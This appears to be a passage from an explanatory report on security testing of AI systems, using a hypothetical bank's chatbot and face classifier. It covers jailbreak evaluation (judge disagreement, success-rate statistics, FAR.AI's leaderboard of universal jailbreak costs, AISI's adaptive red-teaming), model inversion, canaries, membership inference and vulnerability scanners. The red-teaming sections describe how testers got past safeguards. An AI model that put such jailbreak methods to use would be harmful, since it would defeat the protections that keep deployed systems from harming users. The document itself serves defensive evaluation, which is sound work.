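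The five judges also applied very different standards. GPT-6 Astra Pro called 66.5% of the flagged answers harmful, while Gemini 3.8 Flash called only 20.0% harmful. The number of votes required even changed which model came out worst. On TAP and PAP combined, the share of attempts that counted as jailbreaks was:

| Votes required | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of five | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
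| At least four of five | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All five | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 had the lowest rate throughout. Opus 4.8 did slightly worse than Fable 5.1 when one vote was enough, but much better when the panel had to be unanimous. The panel could only remove false positives, because it did not review answers that the first scorer had missed.

A judge that can't decode Base64 might miss nearly every successful attack that uses it but still have high average accuracy. MLCommons therefore recommends measuring a judge's accuracy separately for each family of attacks.

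### Whether the answer is any use

A judge may count a detailed, on-topic answer as a successful jailbreak even if it is wrong. Tests by Cunningham and colleagues showed how much accuracy a model can lose when an attack disguises the request.

Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly check accuracy. They cite later research that found this loss of accuracy disappears as models become more capable, and they conclude that developers can't rely on it for safety.

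Accuracy is easier to check when a task has a definite result. OpenAI used CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that a model either solves or doesn't, to test the best universal jailbreak its automated search had found. With blocking off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak, compared with 83.6% normally, so the jailbreak barely reduced its ability. With the initial safeguards on, the jailbroken model solved 10.0%, and after OpenAI strengthened them, it solved none. The final result applies only to this attack, which OpenAI could study while improving the safeguards.

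### What a success rate means

Studies calculate attack success rates with different denominators. In Franco's study, a TAP attempt is a whole search on one request and may involve many messages, while a H4RM3L attempt is one disguised version of a request. Franco reports success rates on Opus 4.8 of 8.52% per TAP attempt and 0.17% per H4RM3L attempt, but these rates don't measure how many successes an attacker would get from the same number of messages.

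Repetition can turn a small rate into a large one. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success ($p = 0.005$), a customer who makes 200 attempts ($n = 200$) would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one prohibited answer, assuming the bank didn't notice and block the account first.

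Real jailbreak attempts may not be independent. Suppose a chatbot always answers one prohibited request in 200 and never answers the others. The average success rate is 0.5%, but repeating a request never changes the result. A good test should therefore report how success varies between requests, as well as the average.

Testers also need a way to interpret a result of zero. If 1,000 randomly drawn attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be above zero. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which 1,000 failures in a row would have a 5% chance of happening:

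$$(1-p)^{1000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.003$$

This gives about 0.3%. Statisticians call the shortcut the rule of three, because the bound is roughly three divided by the number of draws.

The bound applies only to attacks drawn in the same way from the same set. In a set of 100 million attacks, even a 0.3% success rate would mean that 300,000 work. The bound does not limit how often a person could succeed by inventing a new technique or changing an attack after each answer, because those attacks are not drawn from that set.

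Another way to report results is to compare a model's scores with and without attacks. MLCommons proposes running each benchmark under both conditions to measure how much an attack weakens the safeguards:

$$\text{gap} = S_{\text{ordinary}} - S_{\text{attack}}$$

Here $S$ is a safety score, such as the share of prohibited requests that the model answers safely. If the bank's chatbot answers 98% of them safely in ordinary conditions and 80% under attack, the gap is 18 percentage points. A second chatbot that scores 82% and 79% has a gap of only three points but is less safe in both conditions. The gap therefore has to be read alongside the two scores.

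In the MLCommons method, the model answers each message with no memory of earlier ones. This makes the comparison easier to repeat but excludes jailbreaks that develop over a conversation.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI's main test, in the week of 13 July 2026, covered Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5. It had tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro two weeks earlier. These are the numbers of universal jailbreaks that Timm and colleagues report, with the average cost of finding one by random search:

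| Model | From 1,000 random attacks | From 500 expert-guided attacks | Total | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

Many of the attacks share techniques, so the totals do not represent 448 or 249 separate weaknesses. An attack counts in the table if it is universal in at least one of the five domains. The expert's attacks were more likely than the random ones to work in three or more domains.

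FAR.AI calculated the average costs by dividing what it spent on the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. A real attacker may need only one, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost of finding the first. They assumed an attacker who tries each candidate on eight requests, tests the promising ones on about 100, and stops at the first that passes. The estimate depends on the price of each message, how often attacks succeed and how much the successful ones differ. Ten minor variations of one trick count as roughly one discovery, since an attacker who never tries that trick will find none of them.

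By this method, finding the first universal jailbreak in four of the domains would cost $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Skipping the initial eight requests and testing every candidate fully would cost several times as much. In biology, random search found no universal jailbreak for either model, and the estimate is the same lower bound as for the two stronger models.

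FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes the results more dramatically than the paper does. It gives an average cost of $24 for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain, and presents $58 as enough to develop an attack that got harmful information in every domain. The paper doesn't support the $58 claim, because that figure is the average cost of finding an attack that is universal in at least one domain, and none of the random attacks on Grok 4.5 was universal in biology.

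The figure of more than $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is a lower bound on the cost of finding a universal jailbreak with FAR.AI's methods, if one exists. It comes from the rule of three. All of the costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay. The ranking stayed the same when Timm and colleagues varied the assumptions behind their estimates.

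Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, replied that not all jailbreaks are equally severe. This is a reasonable objection to adding them up. FAR.AI limited its test to dangerous subjects and required success on most requests, but it counted every attack that passed equally. The judges also didn't establish how much an answer would help someone cause harm, and experts considered some of the chemistry and explosives requests ambiguous. Still, FAR.AI used the same requests and judges for all four models. Differences in severity could change how worrying Gemini's 249 jailbreaks are, but they don't explain why the same attacks produced none on two other models.

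### Why AISI broke a model that passed

AISI had also tested GPT-5.6 before its launch on 9 July. According to OpenAI, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing, often within hours. Some let the model complete long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing ways to exploit them, apparently with no loss of ability. OpenAI has little reason to exaggerate the failure of its own safeguards.

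AISI's testers had advantages over FAR.AI's program. They could change their attacks in response to the results, while FAR.AI fixed its attacks in advance. OpenAI also showed AISI's testers the exact wording of its policies, the reasoning of its safety monitor and the classifiers' verdicts on each attempt, none of which an ordinary attacker would have. With that information, they could work out why the software had blocked a message and change the part that had triggered the block.

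The two groups also tested different things. AISI's testers had the model carry out long tasks with tools, while FAR.AI used ordinary chat messages with at most a scripted follow-up. They may have faced different safeguards too, because OpenAI worked to fix the specific jailbreaks that AISI had reported by launch, and FAR.AI tested the model shortly afterwards. AISI expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks.

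FAR.AI's result of zero is therefore compatible with AISI's discoveries. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted FAR.AI's broad sample of static attacks, which were built mostly from public techniques, but AISI showed that skilled testers with inside information could still get past its safeguards. The results don't show how long those testers would have needed without that information.

The previous model, GPT-5.5, had shown the same pattern. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks in its test, but The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI took six hours to develop one that worked on every malicious cyber request in its own test. OpenAI then changed its safeguards, but AISI couldn't verify the final version.

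The time an expert needs to jailbreak a model is one measure of its robustness. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a December 2025 talk, AISI researcher Davies reported successful jailbreaks of every system tested, but for some models the time needed had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months. General ability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks, and Davies attributed the improvement to engineering work on safeguards. A delay of a few hours may stop a casual user and give a monitoring team time to notice repeated attempts, but it probably won't stop a determined group.

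### What HackAgent found

Franco's results show how much adaptation matters even without human experts. These are the shares of attempts that produced an answer which at least four of the five judges considered harmful:

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP (adaptive search) | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| PAIR (repeated rewriting) | 7.66% | 4.70% | not run |
| PAP (one persuasive rewording) | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
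| H4RM3L (fixed disguises) | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |

The PAIR figures cover only part of the requests. The fixed disguises almost never worked on Opus 4.8 or Fable 5 in nearly 47,000 attempts against each. FAR.AI similarly found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 using static attacks.

TAP's 5.02% success rate against Fable 5 is also consistent with FAR.AI's result. The search wrote a new prompt for each request, so each success was a jailbreak of an individual request. The success rate is also far below FAR.AI's threshold of three quarters. Many of Franco's requests concern subjects that FAR.AI did not test, such as misinformation or insults.

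Franco also found that part of the difference between the models came from how often they replied. Fable 5 returned an empty reply to 44% of the TAP and PAP attempts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. Among attempts that got some text, TAP's success rate was 10.1% against Opus 4.8, 9.7% against Fable 5 and 12.1% against Fable 5.1, so most of Fable 5's apparent advantage over Opus 4.8 disappeared. An empty reply is still a failure for the attacker, but a developer needs the success rate both with and without empty replies to tell whether the model has become better at recognising harmful requests.

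The differences remained with persuasive rewording (PAP). Among attempts that got some text, it succeeded 3.1% of the time against Opus 4.8, 0.7% against Fable 5 and 9.5% against Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1, the newest model, was much the easiest to persuade, but this may be partly because Franco used a newer attacking model against it and did not repeat the older tests with that attacker. The size of the decline in resistance from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 is therefore uncertain.

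TAP's success rate on child safety requests fell from 10.2% against Fable 5 to 5.5% against Fable 5.1, which a stronger attacker would not explain. On criminal and economic requests, PAP's success rate rose from 0.5% to 15.7%. If the bank had built its chatbot on Fable 5, this increase would matter most, because its customers might ask for help with fraud. The bank would need to repeat its own tests before moving to Fable 5.1, including those that Fable 5 had passed.

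## How models are tested for inversion and data leakage

A model's owner can run the same inversion attack an outsider would and then compare the result with the training data, which the outsider doesn't have. The bank has its staff photographs, so it can check whether a reconstructed face looks like the employee the label refers to. If it deleted the photographs after training, it can take new ones.

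This advantage can also spoil a test. Wen and colleagues point out that existing attacks produce more images than they need and report the ones closest to the training data, which a real attacker couldn't do. They therefore require a reconstruction to contain exactly as many items as the data it targets. Without that limit, a program that printed every possible image would count as reconstructing everything. The attacker may still generate more items and pick the best, but only by a rule that doesn't use the target data.

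### The standard test for image classifiers

Most studies use a test that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019 with their GAN attack. For the bank's classifier it would go as follows:

1. The tester trains a second classifier, the evaluation model, on the same staff photographs.
2. The tester runs the attack on the bank's classifier and reconstructs images for each employee.
3. The evaluation model labels every reconstructed image.
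4. The tester reports the attack accuracy, which is the share of images that received the intended employee's label.

Testers can't use the bank's own classifier to check the attack's images, because the attack has already searched for images that score highly on it. A second model is meant to provide an independent check, and it is much cheaper than asking people to judge the images.

Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, examined how independent that opinion is. They re-ran published attacks in 27 setups and had Gemini 2.0, a Google model that accepts images as well as text, judge the same reconstructions. These are four of the results:

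| Attack and target network | Images the attacker's generator learned from | Attack accuracy, evaluation model | Attack accuracy, Gemini | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPA on ResNet18 | Photographs of strangers | 91.39% | 28.37% | 90.09% |
| IFGMI on ResNet18 | Faces in works of art | 72.50% | 1.56% | 72.21% |
| PLGMI on VGG16 | Other people from the same collection | 98.73% | 73.73% | 99.49% |
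| KEDMI on VGG16 | Photographs of strangers | 42.47% | 38.07% | 41.33% |

The false-positive rate is the share of images that the evaluation model accepted among those Gemini did not match to the target. In the PLGMI setup, the evaluation model accepted nearly all of these images. Gemini still matched almost three quarters of all the reconstructions in that setup to the right person, so the attack was a serious threat.

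Ho and colleagues attribute the errors to a known weakness of classifiers. A classifier needs only enough features to tell its classes apart, and an image can have those features without looking like anyone in the class. Researchers call such an image a Type I adversarial example. An inversion attack searches for images that score highly, so it can produce these as well as real likenesses. The evaluation model has learned the same task from the same photographs, so the same image often fools both models.

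As a control, Ho and colleagues gave the evaluation models real photographs of strangers, each paired with a random name from the training data. The models assigned the paired name to fewer than 1% of these photographs, whereas they assigned the intended name to between 74% and 98% of failed reconstructions in the main experiments. The models were clearly responding to something the attack had put into the images. The control doesn't quite establish what that was, because a failed reconstruction could contain a faint real likeness that a specialised classifier detects and Gemini misses. But Wen and colleagues found images that look like random noise and still get the intended label with over 90% confidence, which is hard to explain as a likeness.

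The errors can also reverse comparisons between models. Under the PPA attack, a network called MaxViT looked about 12 percentage points safer than ResNet18 when scored by the evaluation model, but slightly less safe when scored by Gemini. A bank choosing between two networks or two defences could therefore pick the wrong one.

### A multimodal model as the judge

Ho and colleagues propose replacing the evaluation model with a multimodal language model such as Gemini. The tester shows it the reconstruction next to four real photographs of the target and asks whether they all show the same person. Because the language model was trained on broad data for other purposes, it is less likely to share the target classifier's weaknesses. Judging 71,880 images cost about $21.

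Gemini also makes mistakes. On real photographs from one collection, it accepted 93.84% of the matching pairs and 4.41% of the non-matching pairs. It accepted non-matches more often among reconstructed images. Four people labelled each of 300 reconstructions, and Ho and colleagues kept the 215 on which at least three agreed. Gemini accepted 95.16% of the images that people considered a match and 22.88% of those they didn't.

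The false-positive rates in the table are measured against Gemini's answers, so they include some of Gemini's errors. Ho and colleagues also report rates measured against human judgement, which are 43.70% for the evaluation model and 15.13% for Gemini. The evaluation model's rate is still much higher than Gemini's, but it is far below the 99% in the table.

A tester can't subtract a fixed error rate from Gemini's results. In the setup with works of art, Gemini accepted only 1.56% of all the images, so its error rate there must have been far below 22.88%. The bank would need people to label a sample from its own test.

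The choice of judge also raises practical problems. ChatGPT-5 refused to assess about 80% of the matching pairs until Ho and colleagues removed the wording about identity, after which it refused about 2%. The collections of faces also consist largely of celebrities, whose photographs may have been in a commercial model's training data, so the model might be less accurate on unknown bank staff. Using a commercial model would also mean sending staff photographs to another company, which the bank could avoid by running an open model on its own servers. Qwen2.5-VL, the open model in the comparison, accepted 88.51% of the matching pairs and 5.50% of the non-matching pairs.

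### Measuring how much data an attack recovers

A judge who answers yes or no can't tell the bank how many of its photographs an attack has exposed. Wen and colleagues propose measuring the distance from each reconstructed image to the most similar training image, together with the coverage:

$$\text{distance} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d\big(x_i, \text{nearest}(x_i)\big), \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{\text{training images that are nearest to some } x_i}{\text{all training images}}$$

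Here $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the reconstructed images and $d$ is a measure of difference, such as the average squared difference between pixels. An attack that produced the same photograph a thousand times would have a tiny distance but very low coverage. Wen and colleagues call a reconstruction exact if its distance from the target data is zero, and approximate if it is below a chosen limit. They add a third measure, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of the two sets of images.

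None of the ten attacks achieved an exact reconstruction. Coverage fell as the training set grew. For PLGMI, it fell from about 60% with 2,000 training photographs to 19% with 20,000 when likeness was measured by structural similarity. This fits the view that most attacks recover what is typical of a class rather than individual records.

The measures often disagreed. Two attacks both had poor FID scores, 337 and 370, but their structural similarity scores were 0.023 and 0.346, on a scale where identical images score 1. Some reconstructions that clearly looked like faces had worse FID scores than others that barely did.

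Wen and colleagues therefore also used a language model. They trained classifiers on between 1,000 and 20,000 photographs and reconstructed the same 1,000 target images from each. GPT-4o then chose the reconstruction most like each target. For Zhang and colleagues' attack, the classifier with the smallest training set won a majority of the votes on 349 targets, and the one with the largest won on 54. Average memorisation was 1.00 for the first classifier and 0.30 for the second, so leakage broadly followed memorisation. However, leakage didn't fall steadily as the training set grew. Under the KEDMI attack, for example, the classifier trained on 5,000 photographs won 227 targets, and the one trained on 2,000 won only 157. The comparison also used the reconstructions closest to the targets, which a real attacker couldn't select. It is therefore useful for comparing models but exaggerates what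 an attacker would obtain.

Wen and colleagues also tested whether attacks use anything the model has memorised, by adding a black square to the corner of some training images. Two of the attacks clearly reproduced the square. Another, Inv-Alignment, never did, even when the attacker's own images included it. An attack like that can produce plausible faces while extracting little from the model.

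### Canaries and exposure

Testers of language models also plant such marks, which they call canaries. *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method. The tester chooses a sentence with a gap, such as "The random number is", fills the gap with random digits and adds the sentence to the training data. Since the digits are random, a model can't predict them from general knowledge of language and can favour them only if it has memorised them.

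The probability of the sentence alone isn't a good measure, because some sentences are likely even if the model never saw them. Carlini and colleagues therefore compared the canary with every other way of filling the gap. They sorted all the candidates by the probability that the model gave them and noted the canary's rank, with 1 as the most probable. Exposure is

$$\text{exposure} = \log_2(\text{number of candidates}) - \log_2(\text{rank})$$

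A nine-digit canary has a billion possible values, and $\log_2 10^9$ is about 29.9. A canary that ranks first therefore has the maximum exposure, about 29.9. One that ranks thousandth has an exposure of about 19.9, since $\log_2 1000$ is roughly 10. Each extra point halves the number of guesses needed by an attacker who tries candidates in order of probability. A number that the tester never planted would typically have an exposure of about 1.

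In one experiment, the planted number 281265017 ranked as the most likely. The second-ranked number differed by one digit and was about 15 times less likely. But the model's most likely first digit after "The random number is" was 0, so someone who just let it finish the sentence would probably have missed the planted number. Exposure measures the risk from an attacker who can see probabilities and searches systematically, rather than the risk from a casual user.

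Ranking a billion candidates takes a lot of computing, so a tester can draw a random sample instead. If 10 out of 1,000 randomly drawn candidates are at least as likely as the canary, its exposure is about $\log_2 100$, or 6.6. If none are, the sample is too small to give a value. In that case, Carlini and colleagues fit a curve to the sampled probabilities and use it to estimate how many of all the candidates would be at least as likely as the canary.

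"The Secret Sharer" reports a test of Google's Smart Compose, which suggests the ends of sentences in emails and was trained on the messages of millions of users. The researchers planted canaries, which are sequences of random words, between one and 10,000 times among about a billion training sequences. The rarest canaries showed no sign of memorisation. Even 10,000 copies gave an exposure, the paper's measure of memorisation, of only 10, too low for the extraction methods the researchers had.

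The bank could do the same before it trains its chatbot on customer conversations. It could plant invented account numbers once, five times and 25 times, train the model as planned, and measure their exposure. If a number planted once ranks near the top, a real number that appears once is probably at risk. The test can also help the bank choose between training methods, because Carlini and colleagues found that two methods could give nearly the same accuracy but very different exposure. The test can't assess a finished model that has no canaries, and a customer's story about a divorce may be easier or harder to memorise than a random number.

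### Comparing text with the training data

For real conversations, the bank can prompt the chatbot with the beginning of each one and compare the continuation with the original. The strictest comparison requires a verbatim match, as in the extraction tests on books. It produces few false alarms, but one changed comma can prevent a match.

Near-verbatim measures allow small differences. BLEU counts the short runs of words that two texts share, and ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them. Wen and colleagues used both, along with a measure of similarity in meaning, to test text reconstruction. When the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 film-review sentences, the average BLEU score fell from 0.169 to 0.058 and ROUGE-L from 0.457 to 0.231.

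None of these scores accounts for how sensitive a word is. A continuation that repeats a whole letter except for one wrong digit in the account number would score very high, while one that reveals a customer's illness in new words could score close to zero. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) notes that a paraphrase can preserve sensitive information without matching the training text, and that text from outside the training data can overlap with it heavily. The bank should therefore check names, numbers and other private details separately.

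### Membership inference as an audit

Membership inference takes less work than reconstruction because the tester already has the text and only has to determine whether the model was trained on it. A simple method computes the probability the model assigns to each text and guesses that the texts with higher probabilities were in the training data. Testers usually measure success by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen training text scores higher than a randomly chosen text from outside the training data. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

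These methods do poorly on large language models. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 of them on OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data is public. Two methods tied for the best average AUC, 0.68. One of them just compares a text's probability with how far a standard compression program can shrink it. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes the weakness to training with fewer passes over larger datasets, which leaves less trace of each text. Some researchers now combine the weak signals from many texts to test whether a whole dataset was used for training.

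Earlier tests often gave better results because they compared mismatched texts. Several took training texts from before 2017 and outside texts from after 2023, so a method could succeed by detecting recent vocabulary. Shi and colleagues matched the two groups for vocabulary and, where possible, for date and quality. They also discarded any outside text if 20% or more of its 13-token sequences appeared in the training data. They then trained a simple classifier on the words of each text, without querying the language model. Its AUC was 0.50, so it did no better than chance at telling the groups apart. When they deliberately mismatched the groups, the scores of the membership tests changed by up to 0.42.

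*Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) reports that stronger membership inference methods can succeed on pre-trained models. But they require the tester to train several reference models for comparison, which few organisations can afford. The study also found no correlation between success at membership inference and success at extracting training data. Low success at membership inference is therefore weak evidence that nobody can extract the text.

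The bank's chatbot is a better candidate for such an audit than the public model it came from, because the bank trained it further on a small collection. *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2025) notes that even methods that use only a model's written answers are highly effective on this kind of data. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes a test that looks at the words where the further-trained model's top prediction is wrong and checks whether it still gives the correct word a higher probability than the original model does. This tends to happen when the text was in the training data. The test needs one run through each model, and the bank has both. For a fair comparison, the bank should leave some conversations from the same months out of training.

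### A test of the bank's face classifier

The bank should first decide which attacker to simulate. A contractor with a copied weights file is the worst case, but a program that receives scores through the API is more likely. Wen and colleagues simulated attackers without the weights by training a substitute model on the target's outputs. The stronger attacks did worse on the substitute than on the real weights, so the bank shouldn't assume that a result for one kind of access holds for the other.

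The bank also needs a query budget for the API test. If one account can send 5,000 queries a day, an attacker can send 150,000 in a month, so the bank might test with 10,000, 150,000 and a million. The tester should train the generator on public photographs that include no staff, and set the rule for choosing the final images before looking at any staff photograph.

People can then judge whether a reconstruction and a set of photographs show the same person. In half of the trials, the photographs would be ones of the right employee that the bank didn't use for training. In the other half, they would show someone of similar age, sex and appearance who isn't in the training set. The outsider trials are needed because a generator can produce a face that fits many people. Suppose the judges answer "same person" in 45% of the trials with the employee and 15% of those with the outsider. Only the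 30-percentage-point difference is evidence that the attack recovered something particular to her.

This test could show that an attacker with the stated access, budget and method can produce images that people match to the right employee three times as often as to a similar outsider. It couldn't show that the attack recovers training photographs unless the reconstructions were also closer to those photographs than to other pictures of the same employee. The test report should also give results for each person, since a few employees may be much easier to recognise than the average suggests. *Deep Learning Model Inversion Attacks and Defenses* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists a model's architecture among the factors that affect whether inversion succeeds, so the bank would have to repeat the test after changing the network.

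Suppose the judges recognise nobody in the reconstructions of 200 employees. By the rule of three, the attack would probably succeed on no more than about 1.5% of similar employees under the same conditions. A different attack might succeed more often, and the weights could still contain recoverable faces.

The failure could also come from a badly configured attack. To check, the bank can run the same attack on a deliberately vulnerable classifier, for example one trained on a single photograph per employee with a black square in the corner. If the attack recovers neither a face nor the square, it doesn't work well enough to test anything. If it succeeds there but fails on the bank's real classifier, the bank has reasonable evidence that the real classifier resists that attack.

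## What vulnerability scanners check and why they miss both attacks

To test its face classifier for inversion, the bank has to run an attack and have people judge the faces it produces. Its security team checks the rest of the software much faster with several kinds of vulnerability scanner. Each kind reads something different and compares it with something people have already written down, such as a list of known flaws or a rule about unsafe code.

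### What each tool reads, compares and reports

A network scanner starts from a range of network addresses. It finds the machines that respond, probes their ports (the numbered channels on which programs accept connections) and tries to identify the program behind each one. Many programs send their name and version in a short message, called a banner, when something connects to them. According to NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008), the scanner then checks the operating systems and major applications it identified against a database of known vulnerabilities. It reports outdated versions, missing patches and unsafe settings, usually with a risk level.

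Besides reading version numbers, some scanners send a known attack pattern and compare the response with the one a vulnerable system would give. IBM's *What is vulnerability scanning?* adds that some try to log in with a device's default credentials. NIST warns that scanners often report flaws that don't exist and miss real ones. For example, an administrator who changes a banner to hide a program's version can also mislead the bank's own scanner.

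A dependency checker reads the list of outside packages that an application uses. Each record in its database names a package and a range of affected versions, so the comparison is simple:

$$\text{report package } p \text{ at version } v \quad \text{if} \quad v_{\text{first}} \le v < v_{\text{fixed}}$$

Here $v_{\text{first}}$ is the first version with the flaw and $v_{\text{fixed}}$ is the first that fixes it. The PyPI manual for *pip-audit*, a tool that checks Python packages, includes a sample report on version 0.5 of the web framework Flask. The report lists two flaws, one fixed in version 1.0 and the other in 0.12.3. When nothing matches, the tool prints "No known vulnerabilities found". The manual also warns that the tool analyses the dependency tree, not the packages' code.

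This comparison depends on getting names right. Dependency-check, another such tool, collects clues about each file's vendor, product and version, then looks for a matching product in the US National Vulnerability Database. According to its documentation, it can produce both false positives and false negatives.

Two OSV records list the same January 2026 flaw in PyTorch, a framework for running AI models, under different package names. *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026) uses `torch`, the name under which Python installs PyTorch, and lists every version up to 2.9.1. *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) uses `pytorch` and lists only two very old versions. A checker that used only the second record would miss the flaw in nearly every real installation.

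A static analyser reads an application's source code without running it. To find SQL injection, it marks every value that comes from a user and follows it through the program. If one of these values becomes part of the text of a database command, the analyser reports the file, the line and the type of weakness. It can find a flaw in the bank's own application that nobody has recorded, because its rule describes a mistake that any programmer could make.

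A dynamic web tester tests a running application from the outside. According to CyberDefenders' *Vulnerability Scanning*, such tools crawl through the application and test its inputs. For each field, a tester might send one value that makes a database condition always true, such as `name' OR 'a'='a`, and another that makes it always false. If the replies differ in the expected way, the application is probably inserting the field's contents directly into a query. StackHawk, which sells security testing tools, adds in *Business Logic Testing* that these testers can detect missing security headers, weak encryption and ways to bypass a login.

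Model file scanners look for malicious code. Many PyTorch weights files use pickle, a Python format that stores instructions for rebuilding an object. An attacker can add an instruction that runs a command on the server when someone loads the file. A typical scanner reads the instructions without running them and compares the functions they call with a list of dangerous ones.

A scanner that looks only for dangerous functions might miss a file that exploits the January 2026 flaw. According to OSV, such a file could corrupt memory by applying an ordinary pickle instruction to the wrong type of object. The scanner also treats the weights as plain data and doesn't work out what the model would do with them, so it could correctly pass a file whose weights allow someone to extract a customer's account number.

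### The conditions for a scan

The flaws that these tools find well usually have four things in common:

- Someone has already described the flaw, either in a record about one product or in a general rule about unsafe code or settings.
- The flaw has a location, such as a package, a line, a web address or a setting.
- There is a test oracle, a rule that tells a test whether the result it saw is a failure, and it gives a clear answer. An installed version, for instance, is either in the affected range or outside it.
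- There is a known repair, often a newer version. A scanner can still report a flaw that nobody has fixed yet, so this condition is useful but not essential.

Jailbreaks fit these conditions poorly. People have described many of them, so a tool could try each one from a list, but the bank would learn less from the results than from a test for SQL injection. If a single string changes a database query, the application is mixing commands with user text, and a programmer can then close that field to all such strings at once. But if a known jailbreak fails on the chatbot, a slightly different one might still work.

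*Why the pentesting playbook doesn't fit*, by the security company NVISO, describes a team that tested a chatbot against known jailbreak patterns to make sure it would never reveal its hidden instructions. Two days after launch, a user got the instructions with a variation the tests didn't include. NVISO doesn't identify the team, so outsiders can't check the story, but it is consistent with how much better adaptive attacks do than fixed ones.

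A scanner also has no line of code to report for a jailbreak. Arditi and colleagues found a direction in the activations of open models that controls refusal, but finding one in the bank's chatbot wouldn't indicate a fault, because models that refuse properly have one too.

A scanner also needs an oracle, a way to tell whether an attack has succeeded. When the chatbot writes a fake message from the fraud department, the web server returns a few sentences of text and the usual success code. A dynamic tester that looks for database errors or pages that should have required a login finds neither. To recognise the failure, it would need the bank's usage policy and a judge to apply it. Even then the verdict may be unclear, because judges can disagree widely about the same answers, as they did in Franco's study.

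Someone could instead keep a list of models that are easy to jailbreak, and a scanner could look up the chatbot's model by name. This would be a true version match and might be a useful warning. But the bank trained its copy further on customer conversations, which changed the weights, so a result for the published model might not hold for the bank's copy.

### Valid queries with correct answers

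An inversion attack may consist entirely of valid queries with correct answers. Suppose a program sends a picture to the face classifier through the bank's API and receives a score of 0.031 for one employee. It brightens a few pixels, sends the picture again and receives 0.034. Both pictures are valid inputs, and both scores are correct. After thousands of such steps, the attacker has a likeness of the employee, although the bank's server never sent one. A tool that examines each request and response separately has nothing to flag.

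Some attacks need few queries, so a high query count is not a reliable warning sign. In the simplest version of the warfarin attack, the attacker needs three suggested doses, one for each possible genotype, and a doctor could have asked for any of them. If the attacker has a copy of the weights, the owner's server receives no queries.

The vulnerability to model inversion comes from what the classifier has to learn to recognise staff, so there is no particular place where a programmer could correct it. A static rule could flag every classifier that returns scores for named people, but it would flag them all equally, whether an attack recovers a clear likeness or nothing. Telling these cases apart requires photographs of the people concerned, which an ordinary scanner doesn't have.

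NVISO attributes the failure of conventional security testing to several assumptions, including that testers can define the right output for every input and that software behaves the same way each time. Chatbots often break both assumptions, but the bank's face classifier doesn't. Its right scores are the ones its weights produce, and inversion uses those scores, so scanners that look for wrong outputs miss it. Randomness can't be the main reason they miss it, because the classifier normally gives the same picture the same scores.

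### The bank's scan report

Suppose the bank runs all these tools in October 2026. Its server has version 2.5.1 of PyTorch, which loads both weights files, and version 5.2.7 of Django. The report might include these entries, along with later flaws in both packages:

| Tool | Finding | Location | Suggested repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency checker | CVE-2025-32434: loading a weights file can run an attacker's code (9.3, critical) | PyTorch 2.5.1 | 2.6.0 or later |
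| Dependency checker | CVE-2026-24747: loading a weights file can corrupt memory (8.8, high) | PyTorch 2.5.1 | 2.10.0 or later |
| Dependency checker | CVE-2025-64459: possible SQL injection (9.1, critical) | Django 5.2.7 | 5.2.8 or later |
| Dynamic web tester | Server returns face scores without a login | Scoring API | Require a login |
| Static analyser | No findings | Application code | None |
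| Model-file scanner | No dangerous functions | Both weights files | None |

The first entry concerns `torch.load`, the PyTorch function that reads a weights file. The bank's code calls it with a safety setting:

```
weights = torch.load(path, weights_only=True)
```

BeyondMachines' *Critical remote code execution flaw reported in PyTorch framework* explains that this setting should limit the file to simple data, such as lists, dictionaries and arrays of numbers, so that loading it can't run code. The person who discovered the flaw points out in OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* that PyTorch's own documentation treated the setting as safe. But a malicious file could still run commands on the machine that loaded it.

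OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) lists versions 2.5.1 and earlier as affected and version 2.6.0 as fixed. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) gives the same versions and classifies the flaw as CWE-502, deserialisation of untrusted data, which means rebuilding objects from a file that an attacker may have written. The flaw scores 9.3 under CVSS 4.0 and 9.8 under CVSS 3.

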